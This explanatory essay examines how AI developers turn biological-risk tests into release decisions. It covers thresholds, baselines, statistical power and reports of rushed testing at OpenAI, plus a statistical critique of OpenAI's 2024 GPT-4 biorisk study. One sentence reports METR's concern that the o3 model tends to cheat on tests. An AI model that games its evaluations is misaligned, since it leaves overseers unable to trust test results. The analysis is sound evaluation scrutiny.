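# How AI labs interpret their own biological-risk tests under pressure to release

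## Background: how a biology test becomes a release decision

AI developers test their most capable models for biological risk, the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The results inform the decision whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Usually the same company builds the model, chooses the tests, interprets the scores and makes that decision. It then publishes a summary in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Companies wrote the rules for this process before any legislature did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

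Developers worry about novices making weapons that already exist, and about experts making new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, has a level for each. A model is at the High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is at the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole production cycle without human help. Until April 2025 the scale also had Low and Medium levels, and OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" in 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, with a threshold called CB-1 for known weapons and another called CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 when it can substitute for the few hundred world-leading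 specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. These levels are called capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that models matter even though much biology is already online, because they can help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which a website cannot do. Cheaper equipment and materials have also removed some obstacles. Anthropic still describes the risk as low-probability but high-impact. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical. They argued that getting information is an early stage of an attack, and that an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. They knew of no study linking better information to success at those later stages.

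### The tests

Developers want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do on a task with the model than with existing resources such as the internet. Nobody can measure this on the dangerous task itself, so every test is to some degree a proxy that uses a safer or easier task instead.

The easiest proxy to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, often multiple-choice, that a computer can score in hours and that testers can also give to human specialists. Models now do very well on benchmarks. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the outside testing group SecureBio, describes a 2026 OpenAI model that outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks. Newer automated tests give models research tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments,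 invents computational methods or runs a simulated laboratory. The prediction test uses only 21 experimental results.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. This catches things that a fixed question set misses, but the result is an opinion, and another panel might disagree.

Written uplift trials use novices as participants. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Such a trial measures uplift directly, but only in written plans.

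A wet-lab study, in which participants do physical laboratory work with harmless materials, is the test that most closely resembles actual misuse. It is also slow and expensive, which matters to a company that releases models every few months.

All of these depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, training or computing time. A model that refuses half the questions looks less capable than it is, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse.

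### From a score to a release

Suppose a new OpenAI model scores 80% on an automated biology test, and staff had set 75% in advance as the "indicative threshold", the score at which the model may have reached High. The numbers are invented, but the steps are those of the Preparedness Framework. Staff put the score into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read it. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as red-teaming or a wet-lab study. The group weighs all the evidence using what OpenAI terms "holistic judgment", so the 80% score alone does not determine its finding.

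If the group decides on a High rating, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the company will stop misuse, and the group advises whether those measures are enough. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and may act without waiting for them. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

Anthropic's process, as written, is shorter. Its experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, are told afterwards. Outside review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model crosses a separate threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information,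 so a worrying biology result alone does not require it.

Governments have some influence over releases. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed US officials the models' capabilities and, at their request, began with a limited preview for trusted partners. In May 2026, it published a document that maps its practices onto Californian and European law and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later, it announced that it was rewriting that framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability prompted the rewrite, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still used the High and Critical levels for biology.

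### Where judgement enters

To get from a biology test to a release decision, developers make at least five choices that the data do not determine: which test to use, what baseline to compare the score with, where to set the threshold, which statistical rule to apply and how to word the result.

The choice of test can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A knowledge quiz may exaggerate the danger, since a model that beats virologists on paper has not shown that it can guide a beginner through lab work. Weak elicitation hides danger, as does a test so much harder than the real task that a dangerous model could fail it. The scoring of refusals also inflated some of Astra's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, quotes OpenAI as counting a refusal as a correct answer because the model might have known it, a choice that leans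 towards caution.

The baseline is whatever the developer compares the model with. Without one, a test attributes everything users achieve to the model. Peppin and colleagues made this criticism of an early study in which students used chatbots to plan an attack and no comparison group had the internet alone. Including too much in the baseline shrinks the measured uplift. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, compares company policies as of May 2025. OpenAI measured against the tools of 2021 and Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was currently available. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the last, no release adds more than 3 points to a baseline that includes the previous model, but the fifth adds 15 to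 a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline overstates uplift as it ages, because it attributes to the new model help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

This is the problem of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, including rival models. Both companies allow the argument within limits. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

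The threshold leaves even more room for interpretation. All six company policies in the Forum's comparison concern help for people with limited expertise, and they qualify that help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what the word means. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Almost any competent model might meet the first standard, while perhaps none will ever meet the second. A developer that settles the meaning after seeing the scores can therefore conclude either that its model meets the threshold or that it doesn't.

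### What a small trial can miss

Another invented example illustrates the statistical rule. Twenty novices attempt a harmless laboratory task. Two of the ten who have only the internet succeed, compared with five of the ten who also have an AI model.

If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 35% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. So the trial found "no significant difference", even though the success rate more than doubled.

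Suppose the model really raises novices' chances from 20% to 50%. A trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 13 times in 100. That 13% is its statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The other 87 trials would end in a false negative, meaning they would miss a real danger. The researchers would need about 45 people in each group to raise the power to the customary 80%.

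"No significant difference" therefore means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. In the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 60.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2024, with eight participants and basic laboratory tasks, and found no uplift. But a trial that small can detect only a very large effect, and the participants who had only the internet did so well that the model had little room to help. Anthropic correctly concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

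Small samples and strict cut-offs make a result of "no danger" more likely. But a team that checks twenty unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of checks, should expect about one false alarm even from a useless model.

Poor wording can make a careful statistical analysis misleading. Both "no statistically significant uplift" and "success more than doubled" would truthfully describe the invented trial, but they would give readers opposite impressions. "Too small to tell" would be more accurate. Peppin and colleagues make a slip of this kind in their table of early studies. The table marks the significance of one Anthropic result as unclear, yet the caption counts every study with an internet comparison as finding a non-significant increase. They concluded from this literature that current models "do not pose an immediate risk", a firmer statement than a handful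 of small studies can support.

### Who has to prove what

Two developers could analyze the invented trial correctly and still make different decisions about safeguards. One applies safeguards only if the data show that the model is dangerous. The data don't show this, so it releases the model without them. The other skips safeguards only if the data show that any uplift is small, say below 10 percentage points. The interval reaches 60, so it applies them. The two rules would seldom lead to different decisions in a trial with thousands of participants, but with only twenty, the decision depends on where the developer places the burden of proof.

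The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from good research. If a model can be released unless tests show it is dangerous, a smaller and weaker trial makes a reassuring result more likely, but the same trial counts against release if the model must first be shown to be safe.

Both companies have at times placed the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of security and misuse protections, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could "no longer confidently rule out" the danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card rates the product High in biology without "definitive evidence" that the model warranted that rating. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in August 2026. The drawbacks are that safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists and that nobody can prove a complete absence of risk.

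Labs usually meet the burden of showing that a model is safe with a rule-out, an argument that the model is below a risk threshold because it clearly fails a test easier than the real task. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about a procedure, it can hardly coach a beginner through it. The argument holds only if the test is easier than the task and the testers elicited the model's best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a rule-out needs an upper bound.

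An easy test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. A model that passes may or may not be able to do the harder task. Once models outscore every expert, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, knowledge benchmarks can no longer rule out help for novices, and the developer must run slower trials or assume the model can provide it. Developers can keep ruling out the higher threshold, Critical, for longer. Mowshowitz, who says he lacks the expertise to judge the choice of tests, thought GPT-6 Astra was clearly below Critical in biology because it had improved little on its predecessor. That inference depends on the earlier finding that the predecessor was below Critical.

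### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that developers read their tests too kindly contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that developers have an incentive to release. A developer that delays loses money and competitive position, and Anthropic writes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The existence of this incentive does not show whether it influenced anyone's decisions.

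A further claim is that the choices lean one way. One generous baseline is weak evidence of this, because honest researchers facing uncertainty make both generous and strict choices. Evidence of a lean would be a pattern across many decisions, with cautious ones, such as counting refusals as correct answers, counted against it.

The hardest claim to establish is that pressure to release caused the labs to lean toward reassuring interpretations. Small trials are cheap, the 5% convention comes from academic science, and secrecy about methods can be a sincere precaution against helping attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also treats a lack of statistical significance as reassuring, though nine of its thirteen authors worked at universities or an independent research institute and had no model to launch. Blaming release pressure would require evidence that habit and thrift do not explain,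 such as a standard that loosened as a launch date approached or an internal record of someone asking for a different answer.

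## What is publicly known about release pressure on safety testing

The public evidence of release pressure is indirect. It consists of testers' accounts of how little time they had, the companies' replies, and policies that set out the consequences of a bad result. Nobody has published an internal message in which a manager asks for a lower biology rating. Most of the accounts concern OpenAI, whose testers talked to reporters. Silence from other labs doesn't show that they test without time pressure.

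### GPT-4o in 2024

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers then squeezed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

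OpenAI confirmed the main facts behind the anonymous complaints, which would be weak evidence alone. A representative of its preparedness team agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough. The team had done dry runs beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

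Commercial timing clearly put pressure on the testers, but it is much less clear that it changed what they found. Employees expected the model to pass, and the team had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested. A bad result would therefore have forced OpenAI to launch a worse model, but not to delay the launch. Outsiders could not check the results at the time because OpenAI did not publish its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) until August 8, about three months after the launch.

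Two former employees complained under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led another OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, who left in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Their accounts are more credible because they spoke on the record, but neither was describing the biology tests.

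### The reports of shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI staff and outside testers had "just days" for evaluations that once took months. Its sources were eight people from those two groups, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* notes that GPT-4 received six months of testing, while some newer models got less than a week. One person involved in testing the o3 model said, in a remark that Outsource Accelerator reprinted, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

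The shortening is hard to doubt because eight people agree on it, and OpenAI mostly explained it in its reply. The company said that automation had made testing more efficient and that it still evaluated models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published four days after the Financial Times article. In it, OpenAI likewise reasons that better models now arrive more often, so it needs automated tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", with periodic deeper studies to check them.

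That is a fair answer for benchmarks, but not for wet-lab studies or novice trials, which no one can recruit for, run and grade in a few days. Unless a developer starts those studies early, a tight schedule leaves it with only benchmarks, many of which are already too easy for the best models.

Some of the complaints were more specific and easier to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for not running fine-tuning tests on its most advanced models. These tests give a model extra training on a dangerous subject to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. The Decoder found that the safety report for o3-mini gave a biological fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o, which could solve a particular task after the extra training. If the same training would also have improved the newer models, their published scores understate what a misuser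 could get from them. OpenAI replied that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

A former technical employee objected to the testing of "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. OpenAI answered that these are nearly identical to the final models. City AM also attributes to unnamed researchers the stronger claim that the company no longer tests rigorously for biological weapons risk. That claim is hard to assess without an example.

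METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, complained publicly that it had less time to test o3 than its predecessor o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. It said that longer testing usually gives fuller results. OpenAI rejected claims that it was compromising on safety. METR was concerned here with the model's behavior, including its tendency to cheat on tests, so its account supports the complaint about time but provides no evidence about the biology results.

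### What a dangerous finding costs

Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, only a model that scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place could be released. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium that year, the highest rating that allowed release. A developer under such a rule has a strong reason to prefer Medium to the next rating up, High, in a close case.

The April 2025 version made a High rating less of an obstacle to release. OpenAI may now release a model rated High once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as refusals, monitoring of users and restricted access, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in how it carried out the work. A Critical rating remains a serious obstacle, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not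 yet done in April 2025.

Developers do most of the work on safeguards the first time one of their models crosses a threshold. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most later releases will need few new ones. If release pressure distorts a rating, it is therefore most likely to be that of the last model rated below a threshold. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross, which makes a late finding less likely to delay a launch. In June 2025 its executives said publicly that they expected some successors of o3 to reach High (Fortune, 2025), which they would have been unlikely to do if the company were determined to avoid that rating.

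Safeguards also block requests from customers. Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology questions, which serve both medicine and weapons. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more transmissible. The company acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines but also to a more dangerous virus. Its 2025 models had narrower restrictions, aimed mainly at novices seeking known weapons, because Anthropic judged those models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

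For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a High finding might mean no release at all. The developer can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and those users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Two of the three kinds of protection against misuse that OpenAI lists, usage monitoring and trusted access, depend on the developer controlling who uses the model and how.

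### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but it must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has released. It must also share information showing that its own protections are still stronger, a condition meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The stated reason for the clause is that a rival's release could increase the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own restrictions would achieve less.

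OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting the clause's conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including models from other companies. The framework does not require OpenAI to give public notice of that judgement, so outsiders might never learn how much a competitor's conduct affected it.

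Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 rewrite, which also covered the threshold for novel weapons, dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic now expects to hold back mainly when it has a significant lead. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely.

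A firm promise to stop gives a company more reason to misread its tests than either of these policies does, although critics can reasonably call both policies weaker. Staff will look hard for flaws in a test if a bad score means abandoning a product while competitors sell theirs. Admitting the danger is easier when the company only has to add filters and launch a month later.

### The charge that labs exaggerate

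Developers also face the opposite accusation, that they exaggerate the danger for publicity or to get regulation that suits them. A frightening rating advertises a powerful model, and expensive safety rules may burden smaller competitors more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation get it accused of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning bending rules to serve the firms they are supposed to control. He has since called for mandatory testing of frontier models by government agencies or organizations they license.

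Bau (2026) shares some of this suspicion, though he describes himself as a big believer in Anthropic's approach. He finds something "convenient" in the argument that a safety-minded lab should build the most powerful AI first, and recalls wondering whether OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as too dangerous meant much. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the theory that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position and sees a sincere sense of obligation instead.

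Amodei provides some of the best evidence for a commercial motive. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that rival companies took an interest once they heard this, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. A reputation for caution evidently has commercial value, but that doesn't show that anyone inflated a biology result.

The two accusations are compatible, because a developer could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still play down those of the model it is about to sell. A High rating is better evidence of sincerity than a public warning because it obliges the company to build safeguards and refuse some paying users, while an essay about future dangers requires little sacrifice from its author.

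### Anthropic's delay and pause in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company's shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

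People disagree about how much difference the six-week pretraining pause makes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the pause will delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Other research continues during the pause. Both could be right, because Amodei is considering the lead over competitors and Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

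*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had nothing to do with safety.

The same essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also said that the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic held back models that it already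 had and could have used, which shows that commercial pressure does not always prevail.

The pause is still limited evidence about biology tests, because Anthropic found fault with its filters rather than deciding that an ambiguous score meant danger. One costly decision also doesn't settle how the company usually behaves. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

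Anthropic and OpenAI may face more such decisions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that many employees at both companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. SecureBio and METR now have evaluators inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". These evaluators might notice if the company loosened a standard as a launch date approached, which readers of a system card cannot do.

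## OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4 study and the phrase "at most a mild uplift"

OpenAI published its first large human experiment on biological risk on January 31, 2024, more than ten months after releasing GPT-4. No launch depended on the result, so a release deadline cannot explain how the company analyzed or described it. OpenAI still had reasons to want a reassuring result. The previous October, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered biological risks from AI, and lawmakers were publicly expressing concern that chatbots could help terrorists.

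OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy on tasks related to making a biological threat. Unusually, it also published enough for outsiders to challenge its statistics. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, and records public data only for OpenAI's.

### The experiment

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone attempted the same five research tasks. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote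 one task for each stage in making a biological threat. Participants only wrote answers, so the study measured their access to information, not their ability to use it in a laboratory.

The experts with GPT-4 used a helpful-only version. OpenAI considered that version too sensitive for the students, who used the ordinary one and spent some of their time struggling with its refusals. One automated count found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The gap was smaller in a second count, which found 28 responses with a refusal or error for the students and 17 for the experts.

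Because the experts and students differed in both their training and the model they used, the study can't show why the experts gained more. The students, who most resembled novices, had the restricted model and might have done better with the unrestricted one, so their result probably understates what GPT-4 could do for people like them. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the students' results anyway, because the students it recruited were older and better educated than intended.

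The study measured the accuracy, completeness and innovation of each answer, the time taken, and the participant's own rating of the difficulty. Graders scored the first three from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4. A Gryphon specialist applied a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, averaged over the five tasks, and the students' gain was 0.25 points. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no improvement in innovation, time or perceived difficulty, and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

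Several features of the design could have made the gains smaller than they would be in real misuse. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and some people in the GPT-4 groups never used it. Sessions lasted at most five hours, though this was a minor problem, since 98 of the 100 participants finished. The accuracy rubric was harsh, because anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that a participant who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as one who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, the scores did not reflect some of that help.

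The gain in completeness, however, could overstate how much more people found out. Language models write long answers, so some of the gain may only reflect people writing more down.

### Why none of the results counted as significant

OpenAI compared the groups with t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two average scores by how much such differences typically vary by chance, which depends on the spread of individual scores and the number of participants. The result gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if GPT-4 had no effect. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and need less evidence to find it than two-sided tests do. This made the study more likely to detect a danger.

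OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and level of expertise. It does not give the total number of tests, but five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise would make 50, and the calculations below assume that number.

With a cut-off of 5%, fifty tests of a useless model would produce two or three false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 92%. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to 5% or less by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. Here the corrected cut-off is 0.1%, so a difference counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tries. Nothing in OpenAI's study passed its corrected cut-off, and nothing was significant under a second kind of test, which compares ranks instead of averages.

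The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Researchers often measure an effect in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. For two groups of n people, a textbook approximation puts the smallest effect that a study will detect 80% of the time at

(z₁ + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations, where z₁ depends on the cut-off and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With 25 people per group, the square root is 0.283. For a single one-sided test at 5%, z₁ is 1.645 and the answer is about 0.7. At 0.1%, z₁ rises to 3.09 and the answer to about 1.1.

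| Tests corrected for | Cut-off for each test | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7 standard deviations | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 27% |

The middle row shows the result if OpenAI had corrected only for the ten accuracy tests. In the bottom row, the study would miss an effect of 0.7 standard deviations almost three times out of four. To get back to 80% power, OpenAI would have needed about 63 people per group instead of 25. If scores had a standard deviation of two points (an invented figure), GPT-4 would have had to raise the average score on a task by about 2.2 points out of ten for the study to detect the improvement reliably.

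OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes". It said it stopped at 100 people because of cost and time, and because each participant learns something about making biological threats. OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat the study without training a growing number of people.

### Footnote C

OpenAI reports that the accuracy gains were not significant, but adds in a footnote (C) that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant".

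So whether GPT-4 significantly improved accuracy depends on whether OpenAI tested the average across tasks once or tested each task separately. A person's average over five tasks is steadier than their score on any one of them, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel out. If scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.3, for instance, averaging would cut the spread by about a third. Testing tasks separately therefore reduced statistical power, both because the scores were noisier and because the correction for multiple tests made the cut-off stricter.

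The footnote doesn't make clear whose total accuracy would be significant. The students' gain alone almost certainly wouldn't be. With 25 people per group, a gain of 0.25 points is significant only if the standard deviation of their average scores is about half a point or less, which would be remarkably small on a ten-point scale. That leaves the experts, or all 100 participants together. For the experts alone, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.47 standard deviations, close to what researchers conventionally call a medium effect. For the whole sample, it would have to be at least about 0.33 standard deviations.

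### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He mainly objected to the Bonferroni correction. He accepts it when researchers try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one works. But he argued that OpenAI had an obvious question before it started, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. He guessed that the mistake was inadvertent.

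This is mostly right. OpenAI designed the study to find out whether GPT-4 improves access to dangerous information, and its headline is about accuracy. It could not consistently treat accuracy as one outcome among many when choosing the cut-off and then as the main result in the summary. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do, since graders scored both from the same answers.

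The uncorrected result is suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI did not name total accuracy as its primary outcome, and a researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the data can nearly always find something significant. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single test that the researchers commit to in advance, which would settle the matter.

Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, which it treated as a concerning level. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level, compared with one of the 25 without it, and Marcus wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed with the model. But five people are too few to support that ratio. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time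 (by a one-sided Fisher's exact test). The true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 31. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which is usually better at detecting differences in small samples, and also found no significant difference. A score of 8 also falls short of success, since OpenAI says that in principle only a 10 indicates a successful answer.

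Marcus also noticed that on all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point level with GPT-4 than without it. Five tossed coins all land tails only once in 32 tries, he wrote, so the result is significant "even by that crude measure." But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent the way coin tosses are. If chance put a few unusually capable biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five about one time in six even if the model didn't help, so the result is not significant by any usual standard.

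OpenAI took a sounder approach in an appendix, adding up each person's high scores and then comparing people. The difference among experts was not statistically significant, but OpenAI described the effect as "moderately large". This result supports Marcus's concern better than his coin example does.

Marcus also appears to have confused the five tasks with the five measures, since he describes the 0.88-point gain as an average over different measures when it is the gain in accuracy averaged over tasks. An unnamed colleague of his predicted that a weighted sum of all five measures would show a "massively significant" effect, but three of the measures showed no benefit, and including them would probably dilute the gain. Marcus also complained that OpenAI had not said which statistical test it used. OpenAI now names the test in the appendix on its page, along with the ranking test it used as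 a check.

None of these errors justifies the reassuring interpretation, because the sample was small, as both Marcus and Walsh point out. Walsh also reports the dispute over the correction, but he is too broad in writing that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant", since the claim in the footnote covers only total accuracy.

### "At most" and "mild"

"At most" implies an upper limit, which OpenAI had not established. The 0.88-point gain is the best single estimate for experts, so the true figure could be higher or lower. If the experts' result only just passed the test in footnote C, the matching 90% confidence interval would run from zero to about 1.8 points, twice the measured gain. If it passed more easily, the upper end would be lower, but it would also be less likely that GPT-4 had made no difference.

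"Mild" is a judgement about how much the gain matters, and OpenAI said it had no way to make that judgement. It wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and it called for research on where to set thresholds. A gain of less than one point out of ten sounds mild, but counting the high-scoring answers from experts in the same data gives the effect that OpenAI called moderately large.

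The rest of the publication is more careful than the summary. OpenAI immediately adds that the uplift is "not large enough to be conclusive". In the discussion, it interprets the results to mean that GPT-4 without refusals "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also released the data and disclosed the uncorrected result in footnote C, which a company set on hiding a bad result would not have done. Without these disclosures, Marcus would have had much less to work with. Steven Adler, a co-author, later criticized the company's testing in public.

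OpenAI identified the flaw in its own method. It wanted the study to serve as a "tripwire", a test that gives early warning of danger. It noted that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while in tests of dangerous models "false negatives are potentially much more costly". A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers, so it is the wrong choice for a tripwire. OpenAI could have given the corrected and uncorrected results equal prominence, but it put the corrected results in the findings and the uncorrected ones in a footnote.

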